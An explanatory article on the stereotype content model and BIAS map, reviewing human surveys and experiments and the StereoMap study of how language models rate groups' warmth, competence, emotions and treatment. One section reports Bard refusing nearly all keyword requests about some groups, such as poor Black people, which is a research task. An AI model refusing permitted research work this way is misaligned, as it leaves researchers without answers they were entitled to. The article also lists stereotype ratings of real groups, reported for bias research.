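# How language models link stereotypes of social groups to emotions and treatment, and the risk to disadvantaged groups

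## Warmth, competence and the reactions they are said to produce

The stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, holds that most of people's beliefs about social groups come down to how warm a group is (friendly, trustworthy, well-intentioned) and how competent it is (able, skilled, effective). Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed it in 2002. In 2007, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended it into the BIAS map, short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes", which links these two judgements to particular emotions and ways of treating a group. Surveys and experiments support much of the theory, and researchers have since used its questions to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to screen job applicants and to get advice when in distress, so it matters whether the models reproduce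 only the beliefs or also the treatment.

A stereotype is a belief about people based on their group. Prejudice is a feeling about them, and discrimination is conduct towards them, on the same basis. Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a module in a free online psychology textbook, illustrates the difference with Margaret, who is 80 and regularly runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes Margaret must be frail is stereotyping. Someone who has negative feelings towards older people, including her, is prejudiced. Someone who leaves her out of a holiday for fear she will walk too slowly is discriminating.

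For decades psychologists, following Gordon Allport, mostly treated prejudice as a general antipathy that varied only in degree from group to group. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that this view leaves out many groups. Americans tend to describe housewives as likeable but not very capable, and rich people as capable but not very likeable. A single scale from favourable to hostile cannot represent these mixed stereotypes well.

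### The two judgements and their origins

When people meet a stranger, they may want to know whether the stranger means them well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence). Psychologists measure warmth with traits such as good-natured, trustworthy, tolerant, friendly and sincere, and competence with traits such as capable, skilful, intelligent and confident. The theory gives warmth more weight, partly because warm traits mainly benefit other people, while competent traits mainly benefit the person who has them. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, describe a classic 1946 study by Solomon Asch in which participants heard a list of traits describing a capable person. They thought the person wise when the list included "warm", but sly when it included "cold" instead.

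Warmth is a trait that people ascribe to a group, not a feeling they have toward it. Someone can rate housewives as good-natured and sincere without being fond of them.

According to the theory, judgements of warmth and competence both come from a group's position in society. Competition lowers perceived warmth, because people infer that a group means harm if it seems to want the same things they do. Status raises perceived competence, because people assume that those with good jobs and degrees earned them through ability. Cuddy and her co-authors call this assumption common but flawed, since opportunity, inheritance and luck also produce status. Believing that the successful are able and the unsuccessful are not also makes an unequal society look fair, which may give some comfort even to people near the bottom.

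"Competition" has a broad meaning here. It covers a prosperous minority that takes university places, but also people on welfare, who have almost nothing but whom others may see as a drain on taxes. Disabled people and housewives don't seem to compete with anyone for resources, and Americans rate them as warmer than nearly any other group.

If a group's social position produces its stereotype, the stereotype should change when the position does. Cuddy and colleagues give the example of Chinese migrants to the United States. Americans saw the labourers who came to build railroads in the nineteenth century as not especially competent or trustworthy. They saw later migrants, who arrived as entrepreneurs and technical experts, as highly competent but still not warm.

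### Four combinations

Crossing high and low warmth with high and low competence gives four combinations. The theory assigns each one an emotion and two kinds of treatment.

| How people see the group | Example | Perceived position | Emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people | Low status, not competing | Pity | Helped, but also excluded |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people | High status, competing | Envy | Worked with, but attacked under social stress |
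| Neither | Homeless people | Low status, competing | Contempt | Both attacked and excluded |
| Both | The middle class | High status, not competing | Admiration | Both helped and worked with |

The first two rows show ambivalent stereotypes, which are high on one dimension and low on the other. Under the theory, many groups should fall there. Fiske and colleagues argue that the positive part of such a stereotype does not soften the negative part and often reinforces it. For example, calling a subordinate group warm rewards it for staying subordinate. Calling a successful minority competent explains its success in a way that makes the system look fair, and calling it cold then justifies resenting it.

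The four emotions differ in whether observers look up or down at a group and in who they think is responsible for its situation. Pity and contempt both involve looking down. Observers feel pity, a mix of real sympathy and superiority, when a group's misfortune seems beyond its control. They feel contempt, which in this literature includes disgust, hatred and resentment, when the group seems to have brought its misfortune on itself and to be living off others. Envy and admiration both involve looking up. Observers envy people who have what they lack, and feel both grudging respect and a sense that the advantage is unjust. They admire people whose success takes nothing from them or even reflects well on them, as with their own group or its allies.

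Whether a group draws pity or contempt therefore depends on whether observers blame it for its situation, and observers can disagree about that. People who attribute poverty to society tend to pity the poor, while those who attribute it to the poor themselves tend to feel anger. Homelessness also provokes more anger when observers attribute it to laziness or drug use. The table shows where Americans usually place each group, but the placement could change with the observer or with how the group is described.

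### From belief to treatment

The BIAS map sorts treatment of a group by whether it helps or harms the group and by how much directed effort it takes. Active treatment is deliberate and overt, while passive treatment takes less effort and may have no clear intention behind it, though its effects can be just as serious.

Active facilitation means acting to benefit a group, such as by helping its members, protecting them or setting up assistance programmes. Active harm means acting against a group, and ranges from insults and harassment to discriminatory laws and genocide. Passive facilitation means cooperating with a group because that is convenient or unavoidable, so the group benefits only as a by-product. Examples include picking a classmate from a minority stereotyped as clever for a team project, or shopping at a store despite disliking its owners. Passive harm means excluding, demeaning,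 ignoring or neglecting a group, and can do serious damage despite its name. In their 2008 review, Cuddy and colleagues include failing to hire a group's members and limiting their access to education, housing and health care in this category.

*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) links these kinds of treatment to the two judgements with two rules. Perceived warmth governs active treatment, so people help groups they see as warm and attack groups they see as cold. Perceived competence governs passive treatment, so people associate with groups they see as competent and neglect groups they see as incompetent. The reasoning is that another group's intentions call for an urgent response, so they provoke deliberate action. Competence is less pressing, but competent groups tend to control things that others want, and people associate with them in the hope of a share. Groups without resources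 seem to have nothing to offer, so people neglect them.

Each emotion goes with two kinds of treatment. Pity, the most familiar mixed case, goes with both help and neglect. The same elderly person may get more help than they want one day and be ignored the next. An institution can do both at once by caring for its residents while keeping them out of sight.

In quiet times, people deal with an envied group because it is useful to do so, but when order breaks down they may loot the group's shops where they used to buy. Cuddy and colleagues cite the experience of Koreans in Los Angeles, Chinese in Indonesia, Tutsis in Rwanda and Jews in Europe. This dependence on circumstances makes the envy prediction harder to test than the others, because a questionnaire filled in during an ordinary week should detect cooperation more easily than violence.

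The second rule matters for disadvantaged groups because low status lowers perceived competence, and low perceived competence brings passive harm whether or not people like the group. The theory predicts that elderly people and homeless people will both be overlooked, even though they attract very different feelings. Being liked protects a group from attack, but it does not stop employers from passing over its members.

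The last part of the theory is that a belief about a group gives rise to an emotion, which moves people to act. Psychologists say that the emotion "mediates" between the belief and the conduct, and *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* describes this mediation hypothesis as central to the model. If the hypothesis is right, emotions should predict treatment better than beliefs do, and among people who feel the same way about a group, differences in belief should make less difference to how they treat it.

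Most of the evidence, however, concerns behavioural tendencies, or how people say a group is or would be treated, rather than observed treatment. The questions are also about society rather than the respondent. Fiske and colleagues told their participants, "We are not interested in your personal beliefs", and asked how others view each group. They wanted to measure shared stereotypes and reduce the temptation to give a respectable answer. Someone who despises nobody can therefore truthfully report that Americans despise the homeless. This is a minor complication when people answer the questions, but a much larger one when a language model does.

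### What "a model's emotion" can mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A prompt is the text that a model responds to. A prompt for a rating might name a group and a trait, describe a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and ask for a number. The model produces that number as it produces any other word, so the answer reflects the text it learned from, its later training and the wording of the question. Researchers often ask the same question in several ways and average the results.

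Many studies compare sets of ratings using Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rank orders agree. It runs from -1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, when they are identical, and 0 means they show no overall tendency to agree or to reverse. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six current models rate 34 regional identities on warmth and competence, and computed rho between the two sets of scores for each model. All six values were negative, from -0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to -0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. In most of the models, regions that ranked higher on warmth tended to rank lower on competence, which resembles the ambivalent stereotypes that people hold. These values only compare each model's own ratings, so they do not show whether people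 would rank the regions the same way.

Ratings of emotion need more care because "the model's emotion about a group" can mean four different things, none of which requires the model to feel anything.

It can mean the model's description of what society feels. If a researcher asks how much pity Americans feel for elderly people and the model answers 5, that answer is a claim about Americans, and it may well be accurate. Of the four meanings, this one is closest to the human surveys. *STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) took this approach, using the stereotype content model to examine how language models represent the way society has viewed demographic groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) builds on that work.

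Linking a group to an emotion can also mean the emotions a model attributes to the group's members. A researcher might describe an elderly woman who has just lost her job and ask which emotion she feels. If the model answers "sadness" for her and "anger" for a young man in the same situation, it has applied a stereotype about what old women and young men feel. This is different from pity for elderly people, and the BIAS map does not predict the emotions of the people being judged.

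A third meaning is the tone of the model's own text. Researchers can study this without asking about emotions. They have the model write a story about an elderly woman, or reply to an elderly woman, and examine whether the text is respectful, cold or condescending. A model might accurately report that society looks down on homeless people and still write about them courteously.

The fourth meaning is how the model acts when it has to make a decision, such as which applicant to interview or who should get the last place in a programme. "Emotion" is at best a loose name for this, since the researcher observes a choice. But this meaning bears most directly on discrimination, and researchers cannot measure it by asking the model what society feels. In the human theory, emotion connects a belief about a group to the treatment of its members. A model that can describe this connection may or may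 not follow it in its own decisions.

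## Surveys and experiments with people

The main evidence for the BIAS map is a telephone survey of 571 American adults that Cuddy and colleagues published in 2007. The researchers dialled random numbers in the 48 contiguous states and weighted the answers to match the census on gender, age, education, region and ethnicity. They chose 20 social groups, five for each of the four combinations of warmth and competence. Each respondent rated one group from each combination, so each group received about 114 ratings.

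Interviewers asked how Americans perceive and treat the group, and respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Two items measured each concept. The words were "help" and "protect" for active facilitation, "fight" and "attack" for active harm, "cooperate with" and "associate with" for passive facilitation, and "exclude" and "demean" for passive harm. Other items covered the group's status, competitiveness, warmth and competence, and the four emotions.

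### Twenty groups and four kinds of treatment

The researchers averaged the ratings of each group and calculated correlations across the 20 groups. All four predicted links between stereotype and treatment appeared, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.77. The table gives the group-level correlations, with the theory's predicted links in bold.

| | Help, protect | Fight, attack | Cooperate, associate | Exclude, demean |
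|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | **0.73** | **-0.55** | 0.45 | -0.24 |
| Competence | 0.08 | -0.20 | **0.77** | **-0.68** |
| Admiration | **0.59** | -0.35 | **0.95** | -0.69 |
| Contempt | -0.63 | **0.93** | -0.46 | **0.48** |
| Envy | -0.06 | **0.22** | **0.57** | -0.39 |
| Pity | **0.51** | -0.10 | -0.48 | **0.65** |

With only 20 groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 in either direction could easily be due to chance. One predicted link, between envy and active harm, is weaker than that, at 0.22.

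Cuddy and colleagues also calculated the correlations over individual respondents. The values for the stereotypes were lower (0.34 to 0.64 for the predicted links), because individual answers include differences between people that averaging smooths out. The correlation between envy and active harm hardly changed, at 0.21. With several hundred respondents, even a value that small is very unlikely to be chance, so respondents do seem to connect envy with active harm, but only weakly.

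Many links that the theory did not specifically predict were also strong. For instance, contempt went with less help (-0.63) and admiration with less exclusion (-0.69). The researchers regard these links as consistent with the theory, but they would also fit a simpler account, in which Americans treat the groups they think well of better in every way. That account does not easily explain why pitied groups received both more help and more exclusion than other groups. Nor does it easily explain the separate roles of warmth and competence, since competence had almost no correlation with help (0.08) and warmth only a weak one with exclusion.

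Housewives are a standard example of a group that people see as warm but not competent, yet in this survey they unexpectedly scored high on both. The researchers checked whether housewives rating their own group had caused this and found it had not. Their best guess is that the meaning of "competence" can shift with context, which would be a problem for any comparison between studies that relies on the word.

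### Which emotions connect belief to treatment

Emotions generally predicted treatment better than stereotypes did, as the theory requires. To test mediation, researchers check how much of the link between a belief and a treatment remains once they account for an emotion. Mediation is full if no detectable link remains and partial if the link only shrinks.

Respondents reported that Americans help warm groups, and admiration fully mediated this link between warmth and help. Admiration also partially mediated the link between competence and cooperation. Pity correlated with help too, but admiration took priority in the mediation test.

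The colder a group seemed, the more contempt respondents reported, and the more they said Americans attack it. Contempt fully mediated the link between warmth and attack.

Pity fully mediated the link between competence and exclusion. Respondents reported more pity for groups that seemed less competent, and more exclusion of groups that were pitied more. Cuddy and colleagues suggest two reasons why pity, a partly kind emotion, might lead to exclusion. Pity is sad to feel, so people avoid whatever provokes it, as when they turn off an appeal for starving children. People who pity others also feel superior to them, which may lead to patronising speech or, for elderly people, poor medical treatment.

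Envy did not mediate any of the relationships tested. The researchers reasoned that envy might lead to attack only when it turns into anger, as it may when people blame a successful minority for an economic crisis. They ran a follow-up survey with fewer groups and added questions about anger and fear. Anger fully mediated the link between envy and active harm.

This makes the prediction hold, but the evidence is limited. The 2007 article by Cuddy and colleagues reports a total of 616 participants for the two surveys, which leaves only 45 for the follow-up. Adding anger to the model makes the route from envy to attack more plausible, but poor groups can also provoke anger, so the route becomes less specific to envied groups.

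In all of these tests, respondents gave their beliefs, emotions and treatment ratings in a single interview, so the correlations can't show which came first. For example, someone who knows that Americans attack a group might infer that Americans despise it. Andrej Findor and colleagues, in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, acknowledge that their mediation results depend on assuming the theory's causal order and that they cannot rule out other orders.

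### Experiments with an invented group

Cuddy and colleagues tried to settle the causal question with two experiments, in which a total of 350 students read about a fictional immigrant group. The students could not already know how Americans treat the group, so any difference in their answers had to come from the description.

The first experiment varied whether people saw the group as warm or cold, and as competent or incompetent. Students expected people to help the group more and attack it less if it was seen as warm, regardless of its competence. They expected people to cooperate with it more and exclude it less if it was seen as competent, regardless of its warmth. The differences were 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), about the same as in the telephone survey.

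The second experiment varied the emotion that the group typically arouses. Participants expected admired and pitied groups to be helped more, and envied and hated groups to be attacked more. They also expected more cooperation with admired and envied groups, and more exclusion of hated and pitied groups. Envy and pity had smaller effects than admiration and contempt, though all the effects went in the predicted direction. Because this experiment set the emotion directly, it is better evidence than the mediation tests that an emotion can change expectations about treatment.

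*Social Structure Shapes Cultural Stereotypes and Emotions* (Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske, 2009), which provided the scenario for these two, varied the social conditions thought to shape stereotypes. The experiment described the immigrants to 120 participants as high or low in status and as competing or not competing with locals, then asked what people "here" would be likely to feel when the immigrants arrived. Admiration, envy and pity were each highest for the predicted group. Contempt should have been highest for the low-status, competing group, but that group drew less of it than two of the other three groups.

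Cuddy and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant to report contempt for anyone, since most contempt ratings were close to neutral. That explanation is a little awkward, because the researchers asked about other people's feelings to remove such reluctance. Cuddy and colleagues also point to evidence from real groups. In the telephone survey, respondents readily reported contempt for groups they rated low on both dimensions. In a brain-imaging study, such groups did not activate a region that normally responds to people, but did activate one associated with disgust.

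Another possibility is that low status and competition are not enough by themselves to produce contempt. Contempt depends on blame, and Americans have heard for years that homeless people and welfare recipients are to blame for their situation, but they had heard nothing like that about an invented group. If this is right, contempt comes partly from what people have learned about particular groups, and the theory's two structural causes would not predict contempt for a new group.

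A classroom version of the experiment asked about individuals instead of groups. As Cuddy and colleagues describe it, students imagined that a professor had assigned them a partner for a project worth 60% of their grade. The partner was either among the most or the least competent students in the class, and either friendly or cold. Students expected to share notes with a warm partner and do extra work to help. They thought they would be more likely to take undue credit from a cold partner or report that partner to the professor. Competence affected whether they expected to take the partner's ideas seriously or avoid meetings. The students predicted their own conduct rather than other people's, but the experiment did not measure what they actually did.

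### Replications

Bye and Herrebrøden (2018), in *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, repeated the telephone study with 244 Norwegians. Stereotypes again predicted treatment, and emotions again mediated the link. The theory predicts that two emotions mediate each kind of treatment (for example, that both admiration and pity lead to help), but the study found only one for each.

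Findor and colleagues still count these results as support for the BIAS map, including for some predictions that the American data had not supported. But the results suggest that the theory's account of emotions is too neat. The American survey also found mostly single mediators, as did a study of adolescents that Findor and colleagues cite.

Findor and colleagues ran a larger test in Slovakia with a representative sample of 1,269 ethnic Slovaks. Each participant answered questions about either the Roma, a poor and heavily stigmatised minority, or the Hungarian minority, whose standard of living is close to the majority's. Half of the participants gave their own view and half described the view of most people in Slovakia, which made four conditions.

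Envy did not link any stereotype to any behavior in any of the four conditions, as in the American survey. In three of them, admiration and pity both linked warmth to help, while contempt linked coldness to attack and incompetence to exclusion. In the fourth condition, participants described how most Slovaks see the Roma. There, only pity linked warmth to help, and contempt did not link coldness to attack or incompetence to exclusion.

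This exception is troubling because the original theory was about society's view, and the Roma are the sort of group it should explain best. Poor measurement may be responsible. In that condition, the answers about "fight" and "attack" were only weakly related (their reliability was 0.22, and researchers usually want at least 0.6), so the two words may not have measured the same thing. Findor and colleagues suggest that participants were responding to contradictory norms, since Slovak politicians often speak of the Roma in degrading terms while the law forbids discrimination against them.

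People can also hold different stereotypes about subgroups of the same group. In *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, Görzig and Ryan (2022) randomly assigned 60 people to answer questions about one of three types of mental illness that differ in perceived warmth and competence. The stereotypes, emotions and behaviours they reported differed between the types. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about ratings of broad labels such as "mentally ill people".

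### Whose view the question asks for

The Slovak study mainly tested whether people answer differently for themselves than for society. Their answers differed greatly, and much more for emotions and treatment than for stereotypes. Ratings of warmth and competence depended far more on which minority participants rated than on whose view they gave (the test statistics were 374 and 18, where a larger number means stronger evidence of a difference). For treatment, the point of view mattered more, with a statistic of 1,754 compared with 310 for the minority. Participants described society as less favourable than themselves. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the questions did not work in quite the same way in all four conditions.

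A Norwegian experiment with more than 1,000 people had similar results for a single group. *Intergroup Relations During the Refugee Crisis* (Bye, 2020) asked some participants how Norwegians in general see asylum seekers and others how they personally see them. On a five-point scale, average contempt for asylum seekers was 2.70 when participants rated Norwegians' views and 1.48 when they rated their own, and average anger was 2.67 and 1.29. Ratings of warmth and competence differed by about half a point or less, and pity was nearly the same (3.31 and 3.33).

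One possible explanation is that people hide their own hostility, in which case the answers about society are closer to the truth. Another is that they overestimate the hostility of others, as psychologists have often observed with prejudice, in which case the answers about society are too bleak. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

A language model that reproduces the original survey's figures has therefore matched a shared belief about society. That belief could be wrong about how much contempt or attack the groups face, even if it puts them in the right order.

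### From reported treatment to observed discrimination

Studies of people's behavior give the theory's claim about emotions some of its best support. Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken (2008), in *Legitimating racial discrimination*, combined 57 studies that measured both racial attitudes and discrimination. Emotions were twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Emotions predicted both the discrimination that researchers observed and the discrimination that people reported, while beliefs predicted only the reported discrimination.

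If beliefs predict how people say they treat others but not how they actually treat them, part of the link between stereotypes and treatment in the telephone survey may appear only in people's answers, not in their behavior. However, the analysis covers only race and compares emotions in general with beliefs in general, so it does not test whether pity leads to neglect or contempt leads to attack.

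Researchers can test the stereotypes more directly in hiring, by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership and counting the replies. Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, gathered 21 such experiments from the United States and Canada. They recruited 787 people online to rate the warmth and competence of the names and other signs, without showing them the applications.

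In the eight experiments that varied names, applicants with more favourably rated names tended to receive more replies, with an average correlation of 0.33. But results varied so much between experiments that the researchers would expect the correlation in a new one to fall anywhere from -0.40 to 0.81. The names also gave little opportunity to test mixed stereotypes, because names rated as warm were usually rated as competent too (a correlation of 0.78). The researchers therefore combined the two ratings into a single score for most of their analysis.

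For other characteristics, such as sexuality, disability and parenthood, favourable ratings did not consistently go with more replies. Four experiments on sexuality gave mixed results, two in each direction. Gallo and colleagues note that these experiments used few signals and that raters disagreed about some of them, so a real link could have gone undetected. The evidence that stereotype ratings predict hiring is moderate for names and weak for most other signs of disadvantage.

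It is also unclear whether hiring should depend on warmth or competence under the theory. Failing to hire someone counts as passive harm, which should depend on competence, but Cuddy and colleagues list hiring as active facilitation, which should depend on warmth. Their example favours competence. People who evaluated management consultants were less interested in hiring, promoting or training a working mother than a childless woman. They rated the mother as warmer, which didn't help her, and as less competent, which hurt her. The evidence from names, if anything, slightly favours warmth. Gallo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between warmth and replies, while the correlation for competence was 0.26 and not statistically significant. Since the theory is compatible with either result, it can't be used to make a firm prediction about who gets hired.

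*The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination* (Veit, Arnu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether job applicants could overcome any effect of stereotypes on hiring by presenting themselves as warm and competent. The study used 13,162 applications in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom, some of which included passages that presented the candidate as warm, competent or both. The warm passages had no overall effect. The competent ones raised the rate of positive replies by about one percentage point, but this effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the uneven numbers of applicants from each background.

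Compared with native candidates, the rate of positive replies was 4 percentage points lower for candidates of European immigrant origin, 7 points lower for those of Asian origin, and 9 points lower for those of Middle Eastern or African origin. Veit and colleagues point out that this order matches common stereotypes of Asians as competent but cold, and of people from the Middle East and Africa as neither competent nor warm. But they did not measure the employers' stereotypes, and plain hostility to more distant groups would produce the same order.

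Warmth and competence may still matter even though the passages failed. The passages were subtle, and an employer who rejects an application on seeing the name never reads them. Stereotypes can also persist despite evidence about an individual. Cuddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who learned that an elderly man was competent rated him no more competent but less warm.

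None of these hiring experiments measured what employers felt, so they can't show that an emotion connected the stereotype to the decision. They also cover only one kind of treatment, and not replying to an applicant is much milder than the attacks the theory links to contempt and envy. Cuddy and colleagues come closest to workplace evidence for the pattern of help combined with neglect when they cite research in which women received lavish praise but not important tasks or leadership roles. Their evidence for attacks on despised groups, and on envied groups in a crisis, comes from survey answers, imagined scenarios and historical examples.

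## Asking models how society feels about and treats groups

In 2023, Jeoung and colleagues used a method they called StereoMap to question three language models about every step of the BIAS map, from traits through emotions to treatment. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked newer models the full set of questions, which leaves StereoMap as the only direct comparison with the American telephone survey.

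### The questions

Jeoung and colleagues used two questionnaires. The first stayed close to the original surveys of Fiske and her co-authors. Each prompt named a group and a trait, such as "competent" or "sincere", and asked how American society views the group on that trait, on a scale from 1 to 5. It covered 37 groups, with eight traits for competence and seven for warmth. It also asked about each group's status and whether the group competes with others for jobs, power and resources.

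The second questionnaire produced the results on emotions and treatment. It covered 98 groups that earlier studies with people had used, including doctors, nurses, Ivy League students, goths, vegans, home-schooled people, homeless people, drug addicts and criminals. The models rated one entry, "Muslim artists", that probably resulted from a missing comma between two groups, since "Muslims" is on the list separately and "artists" is not.

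Each prompt in this version had three steps. For treatment, the researchers told the model that they were studying how Americans perceive groups and were not interested in its personal beliefs. They asked for five verbs describing how Americans generally behave towards the group, then for the reasons behind those verbs, and finally for ratings of eight behaviours from 1 to 5. For emotions, they asked for five words describing Americans' feelings and then for ratings of eight emotions. For stereotypes, they asked for five traits and then for ratings of twelve traits.

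The eight behaviours were the same as in the telephone survey, two for each kind of treatment. The emotion words also came in pairs: contempt and disgust, admiration and pride, pity and sympathy, and envy and jealousy. The researchers averaged "friendly", "sociable", "trustworthy" and "honest" to measure warmth, and "competent", "skilled", "confident" and "assertive" to measure competence.

Two features of these prompts could have affected the answers. One item for active harm was "fight with", which can mean fighting against a group or on its side. If a model sometimes took the second meaning, its ratings of active harm would be partly noise. Models also had to give words and reasons before the ratings, unlike respondents to the telephone survey. A model's ratings depend on the text that precedes them, including text the model has just written. A model that has listed "avoid", "ignore" and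 "judge" may then give low ratings to all kind treatment and high ratings to all unkind treatment.

Jeoung and colleagues ran each prompt ten times per model and averaged the ratings. Bard sometimes offered up to three drafts of an answer, and they collected those too.

The researchers also checked how stable the ratings were, using the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Ratings of the same group typically varied by about 4% for competence and 3% for warmth with GPT-3.5, 7% and 6% with text-davinci-003, and 10% and 8% with Bard. Rewording the prompt, for example by dropping the request for reasons, changed the ratings by about 9%. These checks cover only warmth and competence, so it is less clear how stable the ratings of emotions and treatment were.

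Three people then read a sample of the answers and judged whether the reasons matched the ratings and the keywords. The average scores were between 0.90 and 0.96 out of 1. As the researchers point out, this tested coherence. A model could give a well-argued rating that misrepresents what Americans think.

### Groups that Bard refused to discuss

The models sometimes declined to answer, usually with a remark about being only a language model or about not producing discriminatory content. Text-davinci-003 rarely refused, in no more than about 5% of answers for any group. GPT-3.5 refused somewhat more often, at most roughly 14% of the time. Jeoung and colleagues found that Bard refused by far the most, nearly 100% of the time when the group was poor Black people. It also often refused to discuss poor white people, "rednecks", Middle Eastern people, Mexicans, Muslims, obese people and welfare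 recipients.

As a result, Bard's map of warmth and competence has only 88 of the 98 groups. The missing ten are Black people, Black professionals, poor Black people, white people, poor white people, Asians, heterosexuals, obese people, "rednecks" and welfare recipients. They include all of the 98 groups whose names mention being Black or white.

Bard did rate seven of these ten groups in the first questionnaire, which asked about one trait at a time, so the wording seems to have mattered at least as much as the group. A request for five keywords that describe Black people seems to invite stereotypes more openly than a question about how competent society thinks they are, and Google may have trained or filtered Bard to decline such keyword requests.

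If Bard also refused to answer the questions about emotions and treatment for these groups, its correlations leave out some of the most informative cases. Americans tend to rate welfare recipients as neither warm nor competent, and Asians are a standard example of an envied group. We also can't infer from the refusals how Bard would have rated these groups.

### Where the models placed the groups

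Jeoung and colleagues plotted the groups by warmth and competence and used k-means to sort them into five clusters, to compare the models with the four combinations in the theory. K-means divides points so that each lies close to the centre of its own cluster.

In all three models, the lowest cluster contained homeless people, drug addicts and criminals. GPT-3.5 rated this cluster 1.78 on average for both warmth and competence, and Bard rated it 1.59 for both. The published averages for text-davinci-003, 3.02 for competence and 3.33 for warmth, are probably a mistake, because they are higher than the averages for the next cluster up, which includes lower-class people and immigrants.

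The top cluster included nurses, doctors and professionals, and its average competence rating was above 4 in every model. Another cluster, which included CEOs, lawyers and rich people, was rated more competent than warm. The gap was largest in Bard (4.05 for competence and 2.55 for warmth) and smallest in text-davinci-003 (3.58 and 3.13).

The models' ratings were less consistent for groups that people see as warm but not competent. GPT-3.5 put elderly people in a cluster with average ratings of 3.57 for warmth and 2.87 for competence, which fits the human stereotype. The corresponding cluster in text-davinci-003 was also rated warmer than it was competent, but its competence score was still 3.82, and it included men and teachers. In Bard, the cluster with elderly people had almost equal scores for warmth and competence. Only GPT-3.5 therefore clearly reproduced the warm but not competent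 stereotype, on which pity, and the mixture of help and neglect that goes with it, depends.

The models also differed from Americans on two minorities. Cuddy and colleagues report that Americans in surveys rate Jewish and Asian people as competent but cold, and envy them. All three models put Jews in the top cluster with doctors and nurses. GPT-3.5 put Asians there too, while text-davinci-003 put them in its warm cluster. The competent-but-cold cluster contained mostly elites such as CEOs, not the minorities that have historically been attacked out of envy. Developers may have trained the models to avoid hostile statements about ethnic and religious groups, or stereotypes may have shifted since the surveys, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation.

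A few answers were strange. When asked how wealthy American society considers housewives, text-davinci-003 answered 5 out of 5 in every run, the same as for the upper class, and it rated housewives' status at 4.9. Perhaps it had learned the word partly from writing about the *Real Housewives* television series, whose casts are rich. Housewives had also scored unexpectedly high on competence in the earlier telephone survey. Both the model and the survey respondents may have associated the label with a different kind of person from the one the researchers intended.

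### Emotions and treatment by cluster

The emotion ratings partly followed the theory. In all three models, the top cluster received the most admiration and the bottom cluster the most contempt.

The models probably also reported envy for the groups that the theory says people envy, but Jeoung and colleagues describe the envied cluster in two incompatible ways. They call it lower in competence than in warmth when discussing emotions, but higher in competence than in warmth when discussing treatment. The second description is almost certainly right, because the models' reasons for this cluster's economic success are full of words like "wealth", "fame", "influence" and "endorsement deals", which suit celebrities and CEOs much better than elderly people.

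The models' pity ratings did not follow the theory, under which pity should be highest for groups seen as warm but not competent. According to Cuddy and colleagues, American respondents reported this pattern and felt little pity for groups rated low on both dimensions. All three models instead gave the highest pity ratings to the bottom cluster, which included homeless people, drug addicts and criminals. Jeoung and colleagues conclude that the models' emotion ratings align with the human findings, but the pity ratings do not.

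The difference may be due to blame, which in the human theory determines whether a poor group draws pity or contempt. The models' explanations for the bottom cluster's low economic success give reasons both to blame and to excuse its members. Some of the extracted phrases concern stigma, lack of access and "root causes", while others concern recklessness, choices and the cost to taxpayers. Much writing about homelessness and addiction is sympathetic, and a model trained on it might attribute to Americans a lot of both pity and contempt for the same people. That could be true of the country as a whole, since Americans disagree about who is to blame for poverty.

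The clusters differed less in their treatment ratings. The top cluster received the most help and cooperation in every model. In text-davinci-003 and Bard, the bottom cluster had the highest ratings for harm, though the clusters did not differ much. In GPT-3.5, the competent-but-cold cluster had the highest rating for active harm. This was the study's only sign of what the theory predicts for envied groups, at least in times of social stress.

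### The twelve predicted links

The closest comparison between models and people uses correlations. For each model, Jeoung and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho across the groups, for instance between how much admiration and how much help each group received. The BIAS map predicts twelve links. The table compares the models' correlations with the group-level correlations from Cuddy and colleagues' telephone survey. Question marks indicate figures that are probably misprints.

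| Predicted link | People | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and active facilitation | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Warmth and active harm | -0.55 | -0.44 | -0.41 | -0.23 |
| Competence and passive facilitation | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Competence and passive harm | -0.68 | -0.38 | -0.51 | -0.15 |
| Admiration and active facilitation | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
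| Admiration and passive facilitation | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Contempt and active harm | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 (?) | 0.30 |
| Contempt and passive harm | 0.48 | 0.33 | -0.51 (?) | 0.44 |
| Envy and active harm | 0.22 | -0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Envy and passive facilitation | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Pity and active facilitation | 0.51 | -0.04 | -0.07 | 0.24 |
| Pity and passive harm | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

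With 98 groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 in either direction could easily be due to chance. Small differences between the columns mean little, especially since the human figures come from only 20 groups.

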